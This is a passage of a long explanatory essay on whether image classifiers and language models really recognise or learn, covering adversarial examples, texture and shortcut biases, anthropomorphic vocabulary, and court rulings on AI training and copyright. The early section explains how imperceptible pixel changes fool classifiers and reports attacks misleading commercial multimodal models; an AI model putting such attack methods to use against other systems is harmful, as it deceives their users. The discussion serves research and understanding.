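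The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a related distinction in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969) between seeing a thing and seeing that it is a certain kind of thing. A baby can see a violin, because the violin looks some way to the baby and stands out from the wall behind it. To see that it is a violin, the baby would also need to believe that it is one, which requires some idea of what violins are. Neither description clearly fits a classifier. It outputs the word that would express the belief, but nobody has established that anything looks any way to it. Tests with images can show whether the label depends on the object in the image, but they can't settle whether the classifier is conscious of anything.

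### Images altered to mislead

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a network label a set of photographs "ostrich" by changing each one too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. In the best-known case, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published a year later, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with a probability of 57.7 per cent. After the photograph was altered, the network labelled it "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3 per cent.

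Goodfellow's explanation needs only arithmetic. Suppose that the score for "gibbon" minus the score for "panda" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Now change each by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the changes push the same way, and the difference between the scores moves by

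150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

After softmax, this multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by e^5.9, or about 365. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the difference by only about 0.015. Real networks are often close enough to linear over such short distances for the argument to work.

The altered photograph still shows a panda, so the network's label doesn't match the animal, but it may match something else in the image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced such errors to patterns that predict labels well but are easily disrupted and make no sense to people. In one experiment, they altered photographs until a network gave each the wrong label, then filed each under that label, so a picture of a dog might be filed under "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures. The training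 set would look mislabelled to a person, yet the new network correctly classified about 63 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about cats. In a second experiment, they removed such patterns from the training images, and the resulting network was harder to mislead but less accurate on natural photographs.

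This explains why an image made to mislead one network often misleads others, since they have learned the same patterns. It doesn't explain every case, though. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. And a pattern that predicts "cat" across a collection of photographs could be an artefact of how cameras and software handle fur rather than a feature of cats. The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that the patterns are predictive, but argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that the field needs a theory of artefacts. Ilyas's result is good evidence that networks use predictive patterns to label images, but weaker evidence that those patterns are features of the animal.

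More than a decade later the problem remains. The main defence is adversarial training, which puts altered images into the training set. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 ImageNet classifiers trained in this way. When an attacker could change each number by up to 4/255, the classifiers labelled between 26 and 64 per cent of images correctly. On ordinary images, they scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower than standard networks of the same or similar design. Large multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, are vulnerable too. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered images misled ten leading commercial models in 77.1 per cent of attempts on average, and that more reasoning before the answer did not reliably protect them.

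Resisting small changes to an image doesn't make a classifier categorise as people do either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four attack-resistant classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of them disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices 49 to 51 per cent of the time, whereas the majority view of other people matched those choices about 86 per cent of the time.

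The first figure is less bad than it seems. Each person had to agree with one of two classifiers on every picture, so the average over all four was bound to be about 50 per cent. The useful result is that none of the four stood out. A fairer comparison used 17 other attack-resistant classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

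### How layers abstract

Buckner argued in a 2018 paper that layered networks do abstract categories from examples, which one might doubt if labels can depend on such faint patterns. He calls this process transformational abstraction. He was writing about convolutional networks, then the standard design for images. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) quotes his definition, in which the layers repeatedly transform the input into a simpler format that keeps what matters for the task while "controlling for nuisance variation". Nuisance variation is whatever differs between pictures of the same kind of thing, such as position, pose and lighting.

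A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position. If the weights subtract each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, the five-pixel row (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), dark on the left and light on the right, becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) and the result is (0, 0, 1, 0). A pooling step then keeps only the largest value, which is 1 in both cases and 0 for an evenly lit row. The output now indicates that the row contains such an edge, but not its exact position. Later layers do the same to combinations of edges, and so on, until the outputs stay fairly steady across many different dogs.

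Buckner connects this with an old puzzle about how anyone gets a general idea of a triangle from particular triangles, each of which has a specific shape. He doesn't claim that networks end up with human concepts, as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out. Later measurements broadly fit his account. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that a measure of abstraction rises from layer to layer in a transformer, and from an earlier to a later visual area in recordings from macaque monkeys.

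Pooling that discards the position of an edge can also discard the arrangement of an object's parts. The network would then give nearly the same output for a picture of a dog as for the same picture cut up and shuffled. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks that could use only small patches of an image, with no information about how the patches fitted together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the correct label was still among the network's five highest-scoring labels for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93 per cent for a standard network.

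### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1 per cent of the time. Three other networks chose it between 17 and 43 per cent of the time.

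The preference for texture came from the training images rather than the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on copies of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The network's share of shape answers rose to 81 per cent.

Later work has found several problems with the test. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, and the buttons that people clicked showed outlines of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the score is a ratio, so a network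 that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80 and 20. In practice, convolutional networks that could choose from all their labels named the shape in only 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent.

Another method is to remove one kind of information from the images and measure how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, smoothed away surface detail in some photographs and cut others into six-by-six grids and shuffled the tiles. The table shows the share of normal accuracy that remained.

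| | Texture smoothed | Tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 95% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, not texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply destroy more of the picture. They compared blurring with warping at levels that did equal damage to the differences between categories, and all five convolutional networks they tested lost more from blurring. But blurring also softens outlines, and by one of their measures a typical setting removed 43 per cent of the shape information. I don't think the dispute over texture is settled. Both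 methods show that networks with newer designs and training lose less than the older ones, and on Burgert's test CLIP is about level with people.

Recognising a whole shape from separate elements is harder. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and slowly sharpened, as a child's sight does. The most shape-based versions chose shape 90 to 94 per cent of the time on the conflict test, close to adults. In scenes whose elements together form a hidden outline, the network trained this way named 36 per cent of the outlines, compared with 9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash named 15 and 21 per cent, although their prompts told them to look for a shape. A network trained on repainted images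 named only 14 per cent, so a high score on the conflict test does not guarantee that a network can recognise a whole shape from its elements.

### Tags, padding and backgrounds

Around 1900 a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer questions. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was reading the questioners' faces, and failed when he could not see them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar reliance on incidental cues in image classifiers. The researchers computed how much each pixel contributed to the decisions of two systems trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One system's evidence for "horse" lay largely in the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Without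 the tag, the system no longer labelled the picture "horse", and when the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse".

That system used an older technique, Fisher vectors, rather than a neural network. The neural network in the same study based its answer on the horse and rider, but it had a shortcut of its own. Engineers had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, so the network partly identified aeroplanes by the borders of the photographs. Standard test scores revealed neither fault, because the test photographs had the same tags and padding.

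Larger training sets have not removed shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found that CLIP treated pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. Adding a logo to every picture lowered accuracy from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent when classifying eight kinds of truck. A related medical model matched X-rays of COVID patients by the writing on them. A classifier built on that model was 88.6 per cent accurate overall, but on X-rays from the more varied of its two sources, it wrongly identified COVID in 40 per cent of the patients who didn't have it.

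When multimodal models make mistakes about which objects are in a picture, the setting is usually the cause. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked GPT-5 50 yes-or-no questions about photographs, such as whether a baseball field contains a bat, and it got all of them right. They then asked about objects in the same photographs that were present but unlikely in that setting, and about objects that were likely but absent. GPT-5's score fell to 61, where 100 is perfect and guessing gives about 50. Fifty questions is a small sample, and on a fuller set of 2,000 the model scored 78.6, even though the objects present in those pictures tended to be small. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that an older and smaller model falsely reported an object in 56 to 65 per cent of pictures that showed only the object's usual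 surroundings. Further training reduced this to between 12 and 23 per cent.

### Changes of view

A classifier that tracks objects must also cope with unusual angles. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects that people took at home with prescribed viewpoints and backgrounds. Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. By 2022 CoCa, a much larger Google model trained on images with captions, labelled 82.7 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures correctly.

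Models are still better at naming a chair seen from behind than at working out where it stands. *CueClash* (2026) tests spatial relations, such as whether an object would fit into a gap. On questions of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96 per cent of the time when the flat picture suggested the correct answer, and 61 per cent when it suggested the wrong one. A gap that runs away from the camera, for example, looks narrower than it is, and when the picture was misleading on questions of fit, GPT-5.5 was right less than half the time. The leading models had little trouble with the geometry itself. When they were given a map from above with coordinates, the difference in their accuracy between the two kinds of question shrank to between 4 and 6 percentage points.

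### How kinds of object relate

Someone who takes a thing to be a dog also knows roughly how dogs relate to wolves, cats and cars. Changde Du and colleagues compared this sort of knowledge in people and models in 2025. They collected 4.7 million judgements from a language model and a multimodal model about which of three objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects in all. They then gave each object a list of 66 numbers, chosen to predict the choices. In the standard method for such data, the probability that objects i and j stay together while k is left out is

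e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ))

where xᵢ·xⱼ multiplies the two lists place by place and adds up the results. With only two places, one for "animal" and one for "vehicle", let dog and wolf both be (2, 0) and car (0, 2). Dog and wolf then stay together with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 2), or 0.96. Nobody told the models which 66 properties to use, but most of those that emerged were ones people could name, and they resembled the properties that the same method finds in human judgements. They also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

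This is evidence that the models' categories reflect more than a list of labels. It is weaker evidence about sight, because *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found a similar structure in models trained only on text, and that structure also predicted people's judgements and brain activity. A model could therefore represent how dogs relate to wolves without being able to identify either in a photograph. Whether this amounts to having a concept depends on criteria that philosophers dispute.

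### Human mistakes

People make visual mistakes too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. People can still see length, so a mistake doesn't prove that recognition is absent. A system could hardly take anything to be a dog if it could never mistake a fox for one. The mistakes of people and networks also overlap. Objects in unexpected settings slow people down too, and in experiments that Buckner describes, people shown adversarial images guessed the machine's label well above chance.

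The comparison is also unequal. An attacker can compute from a network's slopes which way to change every pixel, but nobody can do that with a brain. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person may have similar hidden weaknesses, which experimenters have no practical way to find. So the success of a targeted attack is a poor reason to deny that networks recognise things. The results from the 17 classifiers that nobody had targeted are a better reason, because those classifiers saw the same pictures as people did and still disagreed with people more than people disagreed with each other.

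Shortcuts are the most damaging evidence against the claim that classifiers recognise objects, and the fact that people fall for visual illusions doesn't excuse them. Arrowheads mislead people because similar angles are usually real cues to depth and size, whereas a source tag has nothing to do with horses. A person can also distrust an illusion and check it with a ruler, but a plain classifier has no second way to check its answer.

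On this evidence, the classifiers of the 2010s discriminated and labelled well on photographs like those they were trained on, but tracked objects only in part. The multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 label far more kinds of thing and track them through many more changes, though the setting or the angle can still mislead them. There is almost no reason to think that a plain classifier takes anything to be a dog, since it produces a label and draws no conclusions from it. A multimodal model can add that the animal may bark, or withdraw the label when someone points out the bushy tail, and whether such a model takes the animal to be a dog is an open question.

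## Do words such as "learns" and "recognises" mislead people?

Someone who reads that a system "recognises horses" is unlikely to expect it to fail when the source tag is missing from the corner of the picture. Computer scientists have argued for fifty years about whether such words cause this kind of mistake. Judges joined the argument in 2025, because AI companies defend copying books and articles for training partly by saying that their models "learn" from them.

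### McDermott's renaming test

Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. The name doesn't change how a computer runs a procedure, but people who read the code may take it as a sign that the procedure already does what the programmer hoped it would. McDermott writes that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and misleads himself most of all (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He suggests that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. McDermott also wanted to rename the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program of the 1950s, the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". He admitted to the same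 bad habits himself, as Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*.

The test works on the dog classifier described earlier. If its fifth output is called G0034 instead of "dog", the number still goes up for most photographs of dogs, but readers no longer expect it to go up for a dog on a sofa without a test. McDermott's rule requires evidence for a name but doesn't show that the name is wrong, and "until proven innocent" means that evidence can justify it. If a program renamed G0034 could answer new questions about a story and correct its own misreadings, people might reasonably give it back its old name.

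Programmers don't name the individual weights of a neural network, so the suggestive names now appear in the titles of tests and in the verbs people use to report the results, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). One well-known set of tests is called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When a program outscores people on it, journalists can easily conclude that machines now understand language better than people do, although the program has only done better on those questions. Mitchell has a similar complaint about "learning". People who have really learned something can usually apply it in slightly different circumstances, but in machine learning that ability is a separate research topic, called transfer learning. The low scores on the ObjectNet photographs fit her complaint. The classifiers had learned their task by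 most technical definitions, but a reader who knew only the everyday meaning of "learned" would have expected them to label a chair correctly even when it was lying on its side.

Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) examines the verb "know". A person who answers "Neil Armstrong" when asked who first walked on the Moon is reporting a belief. A bare language model given the start of a sentence about the same fact computes which words are likely to come next, based on the text it was trained on. Shanahan doesn't object to all loose talk. Saying that a phone thinks it is in another time zone misleads nobody, because nothing else the phone does would tempt anyone to take the remark literally. Much of what a chatbot does could tempt people to take such remarks literally, so he advises them to keep reminding themselves how the system works. He also distinguishes the bare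 model from larger systems built around it, which can look things up or move a robot. This distinction matters more now than in 2022, because models now routinely run code and read the results before they answer.

In 2024, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Christina Nobre pointed out that AI and brain science borrow words from each other. AI took words such as "learning" and "attention" from the study of minds, while brain scientists took "encoding", "storage" and "processing" from computing. As a result, engineers describe computers as brains with psychological properties and brain scientists describe brains as biological computers, so the two sound alike before anyone has compared them. Floridi and Nobre are fairly hopeful about this, because they expect technical words to lose their misleading associations as people find out more about what the words describe.

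The linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to the label "artificial intelligence" for a related reason. She argues that separate, purpose-built systems handle protein folding, chess, translation and conversation, and that using one name for all of them creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. This is a fair complaint about protein folding systems and chess engines, but it applies less to the language models of 2026, in which a single set of weights translates, converses, writes code and proves theorems.

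### How often researchers and journalists use such words

Myra Cheng and three colleagues published a measure called AnthroScore in 2024. Their program hides a word such as "model" or "system" in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap:

score = ln( P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns) )

If "he", "she" and the like have a total probability of 0.02, and "it" has 0.40, the score is ln(0.05), or about −3. A score of 0 means the sentence would suit a person and a thing equally well. Cheng and her colleagues scored about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers from a 15-year period. The average rose steadily, and papers about language models scored highest. News headlines scored higher than the research papers they reported on. Lujain Ibrahim and Cheng later counted human-like terms in hundreds of thousands of articles and found that these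 were also becoming more common.

AnthroScore measures how closely a sentence resembles sentences about people, not what its writer believes or its readers conclude. It probably also misses some of what bothered McDermott. Computer scientists have written "the model learns" so often that "it" fits well in place of "the model", and the sentence may get a low score for that reason alone.

Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and two colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of news for mental verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as their subject, and found surprisingly few. The most common verb was "needs" for "AI", with 661 cases, and "knows" for "ChatGPT", with 32. Many of the cases didn't attribute a mind to the system. For example, "AI needs a lot of data" uses "needs" in the same sense as "a car needs petrol". Headlines can still describe AI in more human terms than the papers behind them, even if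 mental verbs are rare in the news as a whole.

The public, meanwhile, has come to see AI as more like a person. In another project of Cheng's, more than 12,000 Americans supplied metaphors for AI over a year, and the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34 per cent. But chatbots also became more capable and more conversational during that year, so we can't attribute the change to journalists' choice of verbs.

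### Experiments that change the wording

In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, to test whether the words themselves have an effect. They described the same system to different people and changed only what they called it, using labels such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". The label affected how complex people thought the system was and, for some uses, how much they trusted it.

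In 2024, Nanna Inie and three colleagues, including Bender, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, each person seeing a version written either in human-like terms or without them. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. The kind of product made more difference than the wording, and older and younger participants reacted differently. One possible reason for the contrast with Langer's result is that a full description explains what a product is for, so the choice of words matters less, whereas Langer's participants had to infer more from the label.

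Wording can also affect who gets blame and credit. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with a neural network for $432,500, and Ziv Epstein and colleagues later used a similar case in an experiment. They described the AI system to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent that created the work. The description changed how participants divided credit and responsibility between the artist and the people who had built the system. This result is more worrying than a small change in trust, because a company that describes its product as an agent may get less of the blame when the product does harm.

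In an experiment with 2,165 people, Michelle Cohn and colleagues varied whether a system called itself "I" or "the system" in its answers. The first-person answers made people rate the information as more accurate and less risky, but only on one of the topics. Adding a voice to the text had a more general effect.

These experiments suggest that wording changes impressions slightly in some settings, though the size of the effect is hard to predict. None of the four varied "learns" or "recognises" on its own. They measured trust and responsibility, and trust is a mistake only if the system doesn't deserve it. To test McDermott's worry directly, researchers could tell one group that a system recognises horses and another that it correctly labelled a certain share of test photographs. They could then ask both groups whether the system would still work without the tag.

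### Technical senses, and the alternatives

Engineers can reply that every science gives ordinary words technical meanings. In physics, work is force multiplied by the distance moved, so a person who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it. Nobody thinks that a computer's memory contains personal recollections. On this view, "learning" in a machine-learning paper means improvement at a task with experience, as Tom Mitchell defined it in 1997, and readers who take it to mean anything else are responsible for their own misunderstanding.

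That is a good defence of how engineers talk to each other, but a weaker one of advertisements and court filings, whose readers haven't seen the definition. The technical and everyday senses are also much closer for "learn" than for "work". A physics student soon notices from the suitcase example that the two senses of "work" differ, but the two senses of "learn" agree in so many cases that a reader can switch between them without noticing.

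The plainer terms that critics prefer can also mislead. "Curve fitting" is accurate, since training does fit a function to data, but it brings to mind a line through a few dots on graph paper, useful between the dots and easy to inspect. That picture would have been a poor basis in 2020 for forecasting what language models would do by 2026. "Statistical program" suggests a table of frequencies, but the small network that computes exclusive-or contains no frequencies.

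Copyright owners and their lawyers and supporters tend to describe training as eating. They write that companies "feed" books to models, which "ingest" them and may "regurgitate" them later. But eating uses up food, whereas a training program leaves the original file intact and makes more copies of it, which is what copyright law is concerned with. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, objects to "vague assertions" that models "absorb" or "approximate" the expressive value of books. McDermott's test is as useful for these words as it is for "learn". A lawyer can replace any of them with G0034 and then ask what was copied, how much of it comes out again, and who loses money.

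### Five court cases

Under US law, a person who copies a protected work without permission may have a defence called fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copy, the kind of work copied, how much of it the copier took, and whether the copying harms the original's market. A use that serves a new purpose is "transformative", which favours the copier. Germany and England have no such general defence, and the disputes there concerned the narrower question of whether a trained network's parameters contain copies.

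| Case | Court and date | Material and system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | US trial court, California, 23 June 2025 | books; Claude | training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta | the same court, another judge, 25 June 2025 | books by 13 authors; Llama | fair use on the evidence presented |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London, 4 November 2025 | photographs; Stable Diffusion | the parameters were not an infringing copy |
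| GEMA v. OpenAI | Regional Court, Munich, 11 November 2025 | lyrics of nine songs; GPT models | the parameters contained copies |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | US appeals court, Third Circuit, 29 September 2026 | summaries of legal points; a search tool | not fair use |

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors who sued were the first to compare training with human learning. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) records their argument that using their books to train Claude was like using them to train a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Judge William Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that people may have to pay to get hold of a book, but that it would be unthinkable to charge them each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. He compared Anthropic's models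 to a reader who hopes to become a writer.

Most of Alsup's reasoning on the purpose of the use would hold without the comparison. He found that training a system to produce new text served a different purpose from the books, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave its users any infringing text. Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, and still held that the training was fair use.

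The comparison mattered more when Alsup considered the effect on the market. The authors said that Claude would help people produce a flood of competing works. Alsup answered that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same result, and that copyright law is not concerned with this sort of competition. Without the comparison to schoolchildren, his claim about copyright law needs a separate argument. The US Justice Department provides one in a filing that Sag (2026) discusses in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, arguing that copyright protects an author's expression but doesn't protect against competition as such. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, calls the analogy absurd in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, because no schoolchild memorises or writes at such speed and on such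 a scale.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the rest of the case, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The word "learning" had nothing to do with that sum. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that Alsup had treated the pirated library as a separate use of the books, one that replaced copies Anthropic could have bought.

Two days after Alsup's decision, his colleague Vince Chhabria, ruling in *Kadrey*, called the comparison with schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Chhabria points out that a single person can use a language model to produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He did not object to the verb "learn", and his summary of the facts describes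 language models as learning to understand language, so one can evidently use the verb without accepting the legal conclusion that others draw from it.

Here too, the authors' side had made the comparison. Law professors who supported them argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose and not a new one. Chhabria disagreed for two reasons. People do not read by guessing missing words and correcting themselves billions or trillions of times. Meta had also built a tool that anybody can use, which could multiply creative expression far more than teaching individuals could. The second reason helped Meta on the question of purpose, but the tool's scale also made Chhabria worry about the market.

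Meta's lawyers also played down what training does, arguing that it only collected statistics about word order, word frequency, grammar and syntax, and so made no use of the creative part of the books. Chhabria replied that writers express themselves by choosing and ordering words, so the statistics were a product of creative expression. Critics who say that a network "only" finds statistical patterns usually mean that companies claim too much for it, but here Meta used the same description in its own defence.

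The result depended on the evidence. Even prompts designed to extract the books got Llama to produce no more than 50 words of any of them, and the authors offered no evidence that its output would dilute the market for their work. Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission will probably be illegal in most cases, and that these 13 authors had made the wrong arguments. Sag and the Justice Department object that he proposed the market dilution theory without hearing argument on it. Rejecting the analogy didn't change who won this case, but it will have mattered a good deal if later courts adopt the theory.

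In a report on AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, the US Copyright Office did not accept that training is transformative simply because it resembles human learning. Its best argument is that students may not copy every book in a library just because they want to learn from them. That argument holds even if people and machines learn in the same way. The Office also pointed out that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training begins with exact copies. Barbara Bruni, in *Training on Trial*, likewise wants courts to look at the act of reproduction before they look at the resemblance to reading. This seems right, because whether a network learns doesn't settle whether its makers were entitled to copy the material.

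The Office reached no general verdict on training. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes the Office's approach as fact-specific, depending on factors such as the source of the material, the model's outputs and the market for licences. The Justice Department went further in September 2026 and told the court in the OpenAI case that training on protected text is highly transformative. Its filing describes training as part of a process to "learn and act on statistical patterns", which combines words used for human behaviour with a mathematical term.

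GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models would return the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI answered that its models do not store particular training texts, and that their parameters only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. A court in Munich rejected this argument. It found that the lyrics were too long and too accurately reproduced for coincidence, so the parameters had to contain them in some form, even if that form was a set of probabilities. The judgment was open to appeal.

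In its London case against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its complaint about training because it could not show that any had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability AI imported an infringing copy whenever it supplied the Stable Diffusion model there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith described the model's parameters as a product of patterns learned in training and held that they had never contained a copy of a photograph. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

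The courts reached seemingly opposed judgments on very different evidence. One model had output song lyrics nearly word for word, while nobody had shown the London court that the other model stored Getty's pictures. Neither decision depended on whether the model had learned. Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments had already shown that one network can generalise from some examples and memorise others, so saying that a model learned from the songs does not rebut the claim that it also contains them.

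Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which briefly summarise the points of law in each judgment. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a rival search tool. According to the National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, a contractor used thousands of headnotes to write about 25,000 memoranda for ROSS, each pairing a legal question with four to six judicial opinions. ROSS trained its program on these memoranda to find passages relevant to a new question among some 10 million opinions. ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users.

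This was a clear case of machine learning, because the program's performance at a defined task improved with examples and it had to handle questions that were not among them. ROSS still lost. The appeals court found its use "minimally transformative, at best", because the tool did the same job as Westlaw and ROSS intended it to replace Westlaw. ROSS could also have trained on the opinions themselves, which are free to copy. The court took into account harm to Westlaw's sales and to a growing market in licences for training data. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) observes that calling the copying "AI training" did not help ROSS.

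In a footnote, the court distinguished generative models from ROSS's program because, unlike the program, they can produce original expression. This distinction is about outputs, so a search tool and a chatbot could fall on different sides of it even if both learned in the same sense, by gradient descent on labelled examples. The National Law Review expects the footnote to help developers of generative models when courts consider the purpose of the use, but leaves open whether lost licence fees should count against a highly transformative use.

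The next decision may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the companies say their models "learn" from articles and books and don't reproduce them, while the publishers describe unlicensed copying that produces competing products. Stein will have to decide whether training gives the articles a new purpose, whether ChatGPT replaces the originals, and whether publishers can claim the licence fees they didn't receive, and he could decide all three without ruling on whether a language model learns.

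## Is a network only matrix arithmetic?

Like Meta's lawyers, many critics of AI say that a network "only" does something simple. In their view, it can't recognise, reason or understand, because it is only matrix arithmetic. That sentence can mean at least four things:

- Every step in the network is a matrix multiplication.
- The arithmetic fully determines the output.
- No higher-level description of the network is also true.
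- Mental descriptions in particular, such as "it understands the question", are false.

A network does more than multiply matrices. Without the non-linear steps between its layers, it couldn't even compute exclusive-or. The arithmetic does determine the output, apart from the random draw that a program usually uses to pick each token. But even if an arithmetical description is complete, other descriptions can also be true, perhaps including mental ones. Anyone who wants to rule out mental descriptions needs a further premise.

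### One calculator, three descriptions

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr argued that understanding a machine that processes information requires three descriptions: what it computes and why, what notation and steps it uses, and how its physical parts carry out those steps. His example was a cash register, but a pocket calculator that works in binary also illustrates the three descriptions.

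When a calculator computes 5 + 3, its transistors physically raise the voltage on some wires and lower it on others. One level up, the calculator represents 5 and 3 in binary as 101 and 011 and adds the columns from right to left, carrying a 1 whenever a column comes to 2 or more. Every column does here, so the result is 1000, or 8. At the top level, the calculator is adding 5 and 3.

If the carrying circuit breaks, the calculator adds each column separately and returns 110, which is 6. It still gets 5 + 2 right, because 101 and 010 have no 1s in the same column. An engineer could calculate both results from the voltages, but would have to know about carrying to see why the calculator gets some sums wrong and others right. The electrons follow the same physical laws whether the answer is right or wrong, so 6 is a mistake only because the calculator is supposed to add.

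Even when a physical account of the calculator is complete, two other accounts of it are therefore also true. The same is true of networks. For example, the small network with two hidden units performs a few multiplications, additions and max operations, and it also computes exclusive-or.

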